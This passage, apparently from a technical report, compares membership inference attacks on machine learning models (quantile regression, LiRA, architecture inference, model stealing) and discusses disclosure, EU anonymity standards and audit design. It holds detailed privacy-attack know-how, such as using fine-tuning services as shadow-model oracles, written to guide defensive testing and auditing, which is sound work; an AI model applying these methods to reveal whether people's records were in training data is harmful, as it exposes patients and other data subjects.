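With α = 0.1%, a threshold one point above the score gives a loss of 0.001, and a threshold one point below it gives a loss of 0.999. Suppose a share p of a group of similar records have scores above the threshold q. Raising q slightly increases the loss by α per point for each record below the threshold and reduces it by 1 − α per point for each record above it. These changes balance when α × (1 − p) = (1 − α) × p, which means p = α. The best threshold is therefore the one that a share α of the scores exceed.

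Bertran and colleagues prove that, if training minimizes the average pinball loss, the attack has a false positive rate of exactly α on new non-members from the same population. Because the thresholds come from the target's own answers, the attacker avoids the threshold errors that shadow models with the wrong architecture can cause. In practice the training is imperfect, and the proof covers only false positives, not how many members the attack will find.

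The attacker must choose an architecture for the threshold model, but it can be unrelated to the target's. In the image tests, the threshold model was always a ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, and the targets were ResNets. The table lists true positive rates for ResNet-50 targets, converted from the precision reported at a 0.1% FPR with equal numbers of members and non-members.

| Data | Quantile regression | LiRA with 8 shadow models | One threshold for all records |
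|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 28% | 7.8% | 0.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6% | 9.7% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, an attack that used no knowledge of the architecture found more than three times as many members as LiRA did with the right architecture. Training the attack took 16 hours on a graphics processor, or 128 hours including the search for good settings. However, LiRA used only eight shadow models, far fewer than it needs to work well, so the comparison shows what an attacker with limited computing can do, not which method is stronger at its best.

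On CIFAR-10, quantile regression was hardly better than using one threshold for every image. Bertran and colleagues suggest that it had too little data. The attacker had about 25,000 non-members, and only 25 of them should exceed a threshold set for an FPR of 0.1%. A model can learn little from so few examples about how the threshold should vary from image to image. ImageNet's hundreds of thousands of spare images provide hundreds of such examples. To reduce the problem on the CIFAR datasets, the researchers had the model predict a mean and standard deviation for each image and derived the threshold from those, but LiRA still did much better.

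Quantile regression also did well on tables of personal data, including US census records, where it was about as precise as LiRA with 16 to 64 shadow models and sometimes more precise. These tests are weaker evidence about unknown architectures, because both the targets and the threshold models consisted of many small decision trees.

Later comparisons on fine-tuned models were less favourable to quantile regression. Bai and colleagues tested it against LiRA on CIFAR-100 classifiers with a new last layer on a frozen Vision Transformer. LiRA used 64 shadow models with the target's architecture and hyperparameters.

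| Training images per class | Quantile regression, TPR at 0.1% FPR | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR | Quantile regression, TPR at 10% FPR | LiRA, TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| 32 | 1% | 39% | 55% | 87% |
| 128 | 0% | 21% | 19% | 51% |

The gap is much wider at low false positive rates. With eight images per class, the two attacks perform almost equally well at a 10% false positive rate, but LiRA finds four times as many members at 0.1%. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, Pradhan and colleagues found that LiRA beat quantile regression at low false positive rates even when the attacker had chosen the shadow models' hyperparameters for accuracy.

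LiRA had information in these tests that an outsider might lack, so for such an attacker it is fairer to compare quantile regression with LiRA on the wrong base network. If LiRA lost 93% of its TPR, the 39% in the table would fall to about 3%, still slightly more than quantile regression's 1%. This estimate is rough because the 93% and the 39% come from different experiments. But it suggests that an attacker who can't identify the public network under a fine-tuned model would do no better with quantile regression.

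This is probably because the threshold model's only input is the image. It can learn that the target tends to be less confident about dark photographs, but it can't learn that a particular photograph has unusual features in the target's frozen network unless photographs that the threshold model represents similarly share those features. LiRA with the right base network measures this directly by training other models on the same features.

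### Using known non-members to compare architectures

The work on quantile regression also suggests that an attacker could choose among candidate architectures better by comparing pinball losses on non-members than by comparing overall losses. Bertran and colleagues calculated this pinball loss for their own attack, for LiRA and for the attack with a single threshold. On every image dataset, the method with the lowest pinball loss was also the best at finding members. An attacker can calculate this loss without knowing any members, and so could use it to test how well a set of shadow models fits the target.

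To use it, the attacker would train a set of OUT models for each candidate architecture, derive a threshold for every known non-member from each set, and keep the architecture with the lowest average pinball loss. Unlike the KL divergence in KL-LiRA, this test accounts for whether the shadow models are right about individual records. In the example with dark and bright photographs, the two architectures had a KL divergence of zero, but if the logits have a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker wants an FPR of 0.1%, the wrong architecture's average pinball loss is about 11 times the right one's. The loss is still about 50% higher after the attacker corrects the overall cut-off.

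That example is extreme, since the wrong architecture reverses the order of the two kinds of photograph. Two similar networks would differ much less, and the attacker would need many known non-members to tell them apart. But choosing between similar networks also matters less, so the test would be most useful when the possible base networks are very different. Bertran and colleagues compared attack methods, not architectures, so whether the test works for choosing an architecture is an open question.

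### Working out the architecture from the outputs

An attacker might also infer the architecture first and then run a normal attack with matching shadow models. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2018) showed that a network's answers can reveal much about its design. Oh and colleagues trained thousands of small networks to recognize handwritten digits, varying features such as the number of layers, the type of activation function and the optimizer. They then trained a separate classifier to predict these features from a network's answers to a set of queries. This classifier did much better than chance on networks it had not seen. The approach could also identify which family a larger image classifier belonged to.

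This is the shadow-model idea applied to architecture. The attacker uses models of known design to learn what traces each design leaves in the outputs, then looks for those traces in the target's outputs. Like the combining attack, this requires examples that resemble the target's design. Identifying an architecture family is easier than recovering every dimension of a network, and for membership inference the family may be most of what the attacker needs, since a small mismatch within a family weakens the attack only slightly.

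Oh and colleagues used what they had learned to create more effective adversarial examples, not to infer membership, but their result weakens the claim that an architecture is secret if it is unpublished. The result is particularly relevant to fine-tuned models, where the attacker has to recognize one public network from a limited list and can download each candidate to study its behaviour. An attacker who identified the right network would have its pretrained weights as well as its architecture.

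In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the whole final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, Ada and Babbage, up to certain mathematical symmetries, for less than $20 in queries. This confirmed that the hidden dimension, the number of values a model uses to represent each token internally, was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. They also determined the exact hidden dimension of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, but did not publish it.

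The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. A provider can therefore block a particular method once it learns of it, but cannot take back what earlier users learned or saved.

The hidden dimension is only a small part of what an attacker would want to know for membership inference. An attacker cannot work out the number of layers, the training recipe or the data from it. The result is more important as evidence against relying on secrecy, because outsiders used ordinary paid access to recover the exact dimensions that both companies had kept confidential.

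## What deployed services reveal, and which attacker to test against

Hiding an architecture can protect people only if attackers don't know it. Some companies publish every dimension of a model along with its weights, while others name only its general type or say nothing. If a model is fine-tuned from a public base, its architecture is in effect known, even if its owner never describes it. The architectures of the largest commercial language models are often secret, but training shadow models of them would cost too much for almost any outsider even if the designs were public.

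### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but part of the fall may be because they made several indicators stricter.

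Four of the indicators concern the model itself. A company scores on them by disclosing:

- its basic properties, including its size, components and architecture
- a detailed description of the architecture
- any model it was derived from
- the time and computation needed to run it on a specified task

Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored no points on any of the four indicators in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

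A company scores on the first indicator only if it discloses all of the basic properties, so a company that scores zero can still have disclosed something useful to an attacker. The index assessed Google on Gemini 2.5, which Google had described in its technical report as a sparse mixture-of-experts model, meaning that each token passes through only some parts of the network. An attacker who read this would know the type of network but probably not its dimensions.

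The index covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and other models of that generation (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025). Companies have since released newer models. The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but doesn't give the model's architecture or size. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires, gives more detail about the data but also omits the architecture. The model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and its sources included Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

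Developers of open-weight models cannot keep the architecture secret, because nobody can run a model without knowing how its layers connect. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports, from the published configuration, that Google's Gemma 4 31B has 60 layers and represents each token with 5,376 numbers. Google Cloud's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* describes a related model that Google sells access to as a hosted service. Customers of that service send inputs and read outputs, as with any black-box model, but they can also look up the model's whole design.

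Some companies release both open-weight and closed models. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, 2025) describes OpenAI's open-weight models as mixture-of-experts transformers. An attacker might take these models as a clue to the design of the company's closed models, but could not easily check how similar the designs are.

Companies can become more secretive over time. Wan and colleagues point out that AI21 Labs disclosed its model's training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Such secrecy helps protect only newer models, because an attacker can still use what a company has already published about older ones.

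### Models built on a named base

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually leaves almost all of its structure unchanged. If a company fine-tunes Gemma 4 31B on its customers' letters, the result still has 60 layers of the same width. An attacker who learns the name of the base model therefore knows the architecture and can also download the pretrained weights. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, using the wrong base reduced LiRA's TPR by nearly 93%.

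The attack by Ilić and colleagues requires the base model but not knowledge of the training data's distribution.

Knowing the name of the base model is less useful if that model is closed. Google DeepMind (2026) discloses that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model for controlling robots, is based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, and refers readers to that model's documentation for the architecture. Outsiders cannot download Gemini 3.5 Flash and fine-tune it on their own hardware.

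If a provider lets customers fine-tune a closed model, an attacker can sign up as a customer, fine-tune the same base model on records they choose, and use the results as shadow models. These share the target's architecture and start from the same pretrained weights, even though the attacker has seen neither. The service acts as a training oracle, like the ones Shokri and colleagues used in 2016. A hospital that fine-tunes a closed model through such a service should not expect the secrecy of the base model to protect its patients from the provider's other customers.

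Cloud training services that choose the architecture automatically can serve as oracles in the same way. If customers supply their own training code, the service doesn't help the attacker, and how secret the architecture stays depends on the customer.

| Target | What an outsider can know about the architecture | How an outsider can build shadow models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned from a named open-weight model | Everything | Fine-tune the same base |
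| Fine-tuned from an unnamed open-weight model | A list of candidates | Fine-tune each candidate |
| Fine-tuned from a closed model through a service | The name of the base | Use the same service, if it is open to others |
| Built by an automated training service | Sometimes the type of model | Use the same service |
| Trained from scratch with the developer's own code | Whatever the developer publishes or leaks | Guess the design and train from scratch |
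| Large closed language model | Often only the type of network | Usually too expensive |

### Shadow-model attacks on language models at scale

The best evidence on large pretrained models comes from Hayes and colleagues, because neither cost nor secrecy limited their attack. They trained 4,000 or more models, each on a random half of a set of texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. Every shadow model had the target's architecture. They trained in a single pass over the data with about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a fixed amount of computation. They then ran LiRA with 128 shadow models, using the target's loss on each text.

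| Parameters in the target | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The results do not rise or fall steadily with model size, so they are hard to extrapolate to a much larger commercial model. In these tests, training data grew along with the model. When Hayes and colleagues instead trained models of different sizes on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger ones leaked more at every false positive rate they checked.

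Repeating the data made the attack stronger by some measures. Against a model with 44 million parameters, the attack's AUC was 0.620 after one training pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it. With 140 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. But at very low false positive rates, the attack sometimes found fewer members after later passes than after earlier ones. An attacker who can tolerate only a few false positives might therefore gain nothing from the extra repetition.

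Even the attack's most confident answers were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for the 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members and 287 were not. Members and non-members were equally common overall, so members were about 2.5 times as likely as non-members to score this high. If only 1% of the texts had been members, the same ratio would give a precision of about 2%.

Texts seen late in training were more exposed than those seen early, and longer texts tended to be more exposed than short ones. For many texts, the attack's chance of correctly identifying them as members was close to 50%, and changing the random seed could move it above or below that level.

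These experiments help to show that cost is the main obstacle to attacks on pretraining data, and publishing the architecture would not remove it. An open-weight model's architecture is already public, yet an outsider still can't afford to train 128 copies of a large one from scratch. The biggest model that Hayes and colleagues attacked trained on about 20 billion tokens, while GPT-6 Astra trained on at least 500 times as much text. A well-funded attacker would next need a good imitation of the training data, which companies describe only in broad terms.

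When the target is a fine-tuned model, the attacker's main problem is to identify the base model, because training a new last layer or a small set of added weights can take little compute. The fine-tuning data is also more likely to be sensitive than the pretraining data, because companies often fine-tune on their own customers' or patients' records. Training may pass over these records several times.

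Hayes and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on what weaker attacks could achieve in this setting, although a new method might use information that LiRA ignores.

### What official bodies ask

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives providers a common vocabulary, including the term "gray-box" for attackers who know the architecture but not the weights. Providers still have to decide which attacker to test against.

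Researchers do not always use these terms consistently. *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* calls its own attack "white-box" because the attacker knows the architecture and the data distribution. A few paragraphs later, it defines white-box attackers as having the weights and puts knowledge of the architecture under "grey-box". A provider who commissions a test should therefore ask for a list of everything the attacker knows instead of relying on the label.

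European data protection law gives more guidance on which attacker matters. It does not apply to anonymous information, so a developer may want to show that a trained model is anonymous. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use. The Board includes membership inference among the attacks a developer can test for.

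This standard is stricter than one based on what a typical outsider knows today, but it does not assume that attackers know everything. If a hospital's model uses a public base, that base is easy to find and download, so an authority should assume that an attacker will do so. If the architecture is confidential, the authority has to consider whether someone could guess it, buy it, obtain it from an employee or recover it from queries. The Board also expects authorities to consider unintended disclosure of the model itself, which would reveal the architecture.

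The same assessment should include cost. Training 128 copies of a large language model would be hard to call reasonably likely, but training 128 last layers on top of a public network would not.

### Protection that does not depend on secrecy

Hiding the architecture takes a provider little effort and sometimes weakens an attack. But this protection can fail suddenly, without the provider noticing. Other measures still protect people after the design becomes public.

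| Measure | How it helps | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the architecture | The attacker has to guess, search or use another method | Fails if the base is public or the design leaks |
| Limiting outputs | The attacker gets less information from each query | Some attacks need only the predicted label |
| Reducing overfitting | Members and non-members get more similar outputs | Unusual records may still be exposed |
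| Differential privacy | Limits every attacker | Can reduce accuracy, and a weak guarantee may allow almost any attack |

Limits on outputs belong to the service, not the model. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 to the public. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards are unrelated to membership inference, but a provider could similarly offer one model through two services and return confidence values from only one of them. The model behind both would contain the same traces of its training data, so an attacker with access to the less restricted service could avoid the limit.

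Reducing overfitting changes the model itself, so it helps against attackers whatever method they use. In Jebreel and Sánchez's tests, combining it with transfer learning cut LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 by more than nine-tenths, even though the attacker knew the architecture. An attacker lost about the same proportion against Pradhan and colleagues' targets by using the wrong base network, but would regain it by finding the right one.

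Jebreel and Sánchez also propose a way to monitor the risk without running an attack. The developer divides the model's average loss on new data by its average loss on training data, so losses of 0.30 and 0.01 give a ratio of 30. Attacks were more successful at higher ratios, and the ratio could be large even when the model's accuracy on the two sets was similar. Because the ratio is based on averages, it could be low while a few patients with rare conditions remained exposed.

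Of these measures, only differential privacy has a guarantee that covers future attacks. Jebreel and Sánchez regard ε of 1 or less as meaningful protection, but note that it takes a lot of extra computation and reduces accuracy, and that few companies have adopted it for these reasons. A provider that can't accept the extra computation and lower accuracy has to rely on attack results, so its choice of attacker matters more.

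### A hospital classifier fine-tuned from a public model

A hypothetical hospital has X-rays from 20,000 patients. It trains a new last layer for a public image network using 10,000 of them, and lets outside clinics send X-rays to the model. Someone with an account at one of the clinics wants to know whether a particular patient was in the training data.

| Item | What the attacker can have | What the hospital should test |
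|---|---|---|
| Record | The patient's X-ray, from another clinic or a leak | Give the attacker the exact image |
| Access | Queries through a clinic's account | Run the attack with and without the service's query limit |
| Outputs | Whatever the service returns to clinics | Use the same outputs |
| Architecture | The public network, if the hospital has named it, or a short list | Use the correct network |
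| Pretrained weights | A free download | Start from the same weights |
| Hyperparameters | Usually unpublished, but searchable by comparing losses | Use the correct ones |
| Shadow data | Public X-ray collections or another hospital's images | Test once with outside images and once with the hospital's own |
| Threshold | Set from shadow models and known non-members | Report results with this threshold and with one set on the target |
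| Chance of membership beforehand | 50% for a known patient, much lower for a member of the public | Calculate precision for both |
| Computation | A few days on one graphics processor | Train at least 128 shadow models |

The amount of computation is realistic because the attacker trains only a last layer for each shadow model. If one takes a minute to train, 128 take just over two hours. Searching for the hyperparameters with KL-LiRA raises the total to 447 models, or about seven and a half hours. Searching across five possible base networks as well raises it to 1,727 models, or about 29 hours.

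Suppose the attack finds 2.4% of members at a 0.1% FPR, as LiRA did on CIFAR-100 against targets trained with transfer learning. If the attacker tests all 20,000 patients, the attack correctly flags 240 members and wrongly flags 10 non-members, for a precision of 96%. If a person had only a 1% chance of being in the data beforehand, a flag would have about a 20% chance of being correct.

Now suppose the attacker uses the wrong base network and loses 93% of those identifications. The attack finds about 17 members and still wrongly flags 10 non-members, so precision falls to 63%. The hospital should still base its decision on the first result, even if it has never named the network, because an attacker could test several popular networks in little more than a day, and the name might appear in a research article or a supplier's documentation.

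The threat model should also include the developer's behaviour. Jebreel and Sánchez assume a practical developer who uses standard measures against overfitting, and the hospital should likewise test the model it intends to release. Testing a deliberately overtrained stand-in would exaggerate the risk, and testing one trained on more patients might understate it.

### A closed language-model service

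The situation is very different for a publisher that wants to know whether a company trained a closed language model on one of its articles.

| Item | What the outsider can have | What the provider can test |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The full article | Articles known to be in or out of the data |
| Access | Paid queries | Unlimited queries |
| Outputs | Generated text, and token probabilities if the service returns them | The exact loss on every text |
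| Architecture | Often only the type of network | The true architecture, at smaller sizes |
| Weights | None | All of them |
| Training settings | Mostly unpublished | The true settings |
| Shadow data | Public web text, with an unknown resemblance to the target's data | Random halves of the real training data |
| Threshold | Set with texts that may differ in date or style from the members | Set with comparable texts left out on purpose |
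| Computation | Enough for small shadow models | Enough for many mid-sized ones |

Not knowing the target's architecture is only one of the outsider's difficulties, and probably not the largest. LiRA, as Hayes and colleagues used it, requires the target's loss on the article, which the outsider cannot calculate if the service returns only generated text. Small shadow models trained on public web pages would also differ from the target in size, data and training settings, so if the attack failed, the outsider would not know which difference caused the failure.

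Instead of imitating this outsider, the provider could train a series of smaller models with its own architecture and data, leave out a random half of the texts each time, and measure how exposure changes with model size. The fixed-data tests by Hayes and colleagues suggest that the provider should vary model size and the amount of data separately, since changing both at once can hide a trend.

It should also test different kinds of data separately. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra indicates that the company may train on users' interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, depending on their settings, and that it filters the data to reduce personal information. A private conversation is more sensitive than a public web page. If a provider trains on such conversations late in the process or more than once, a test on ordinary web text could miss the part of training that exposes people most.

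A provider can test the full-sized model for memorization directly by writing several thousand artificial texts, adding a random half to the training data and comparing the trained model's losses on the two halves. This needs no shadow models, but artificial texts may be easier or harder to memorize than real ones.

### Matching the test to its purpose

In an internal audit, a provider should test against the strongest attacker it can build by copying the target's architecture, running several attacks, and checking individual records as well as the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. If the provider also wants to know how much protection it gets from keeping the architecture secret, it can rerun the attacks with a plausible wrong architecture and report the difference.

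A regulator deciding whether a model is anonymous needs results from both the matched attack, which shows the risk if the architecture becomes known, and the mismatched attack, which shows the risk while it stays secret. If both attacks are weak, the regulator does not have to determine how secret the architecture is. If only the mismatched attack is weak, the claim of anonymity depends on that secrecy, and the provider should have to explain who knows the architecture and how long it will stay confidential. A regulator can ask the provider to run the matched attack without making the architecture public.

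Membership inference should not be the regulator's only test. Hayes and colleagues checked whether the model would reproduce the 713 members among their 1,000 highest-scoring texts. They gave it the first 50 tokens of each text and measured how likely it was to produce the next 50. Even for the most easily extracted member, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. An attacker can therefore infer that a text was in the training data even when the model is very unlikely to repeat it, and a good result on one test is little evidence of a good result on the other.

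A privacy auditor can use an attack that only works with inside information. Someone trying to prove that a company used their data usually has no such information, and has to convince others that a positive result is not a false alarm. They therefore need a false positive rate that they can justify without knowing how the target works.

For a model fine-tuned from an open-weight base, this may be feasible. Ilić and colleagues give a copyright holder as an example of a possible user of their attack. Against unfamiliar transformers, the attack found 17.1% of members on average at a 0.1% FPR. If a company had fine-tuned such a model on all 1,000 of a publisher's articles, the attack would flag about 171 of them, compared with about one if the company had used none. The publisher could then make a strong case that the company had trained on its collection, even though the attack missed most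 of the articles. To set the threshold, the publisher would need comparable texts that the company could not have used. It would also need the model's scores for every token in its vocabulary.

For a closed model, a claimant can prepare the evidence before publishing:

1. The author writes 1,000 versions of a distinctive sentence, equally natural and differing only in details such as invented names or numbers.

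2. The author picks one version at random, publishes it and keeps the other 999 private, with a dated record of all of them.

3. After the company releases its model, the author measures how probable the model finds each version.

4. If the published version ranks first, the author has evidence that the model trained on it. If the model had never seen any of the versions, each would be equally likely to rank first, so the chance of this happening by accident is 1 in 1,000.

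The calculation holds for any architecture because the randomness comes from the author's choice, not from the model. If the published version ranks r-th among k versions, the probability of ranking at least that high by chance is r/k. The author needs a service that returns probabilities for supplied text, or some substitute for them. A positive result shows only that the sentence reached the training data, and the company may have obtained it from another site that had copied the article.

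An author who did not prepare has weaker options. OpenAI's summary names Common Crawl and describes the kinds of websites it collected from, but does not show whether a particular article was in the data. A court-ordered search of the company's training records would be more reliable than any attack. A negative result from an attack would not clear the company, since even the matched attacks by Hayes and colleagues missed most members at low false-positive rates.
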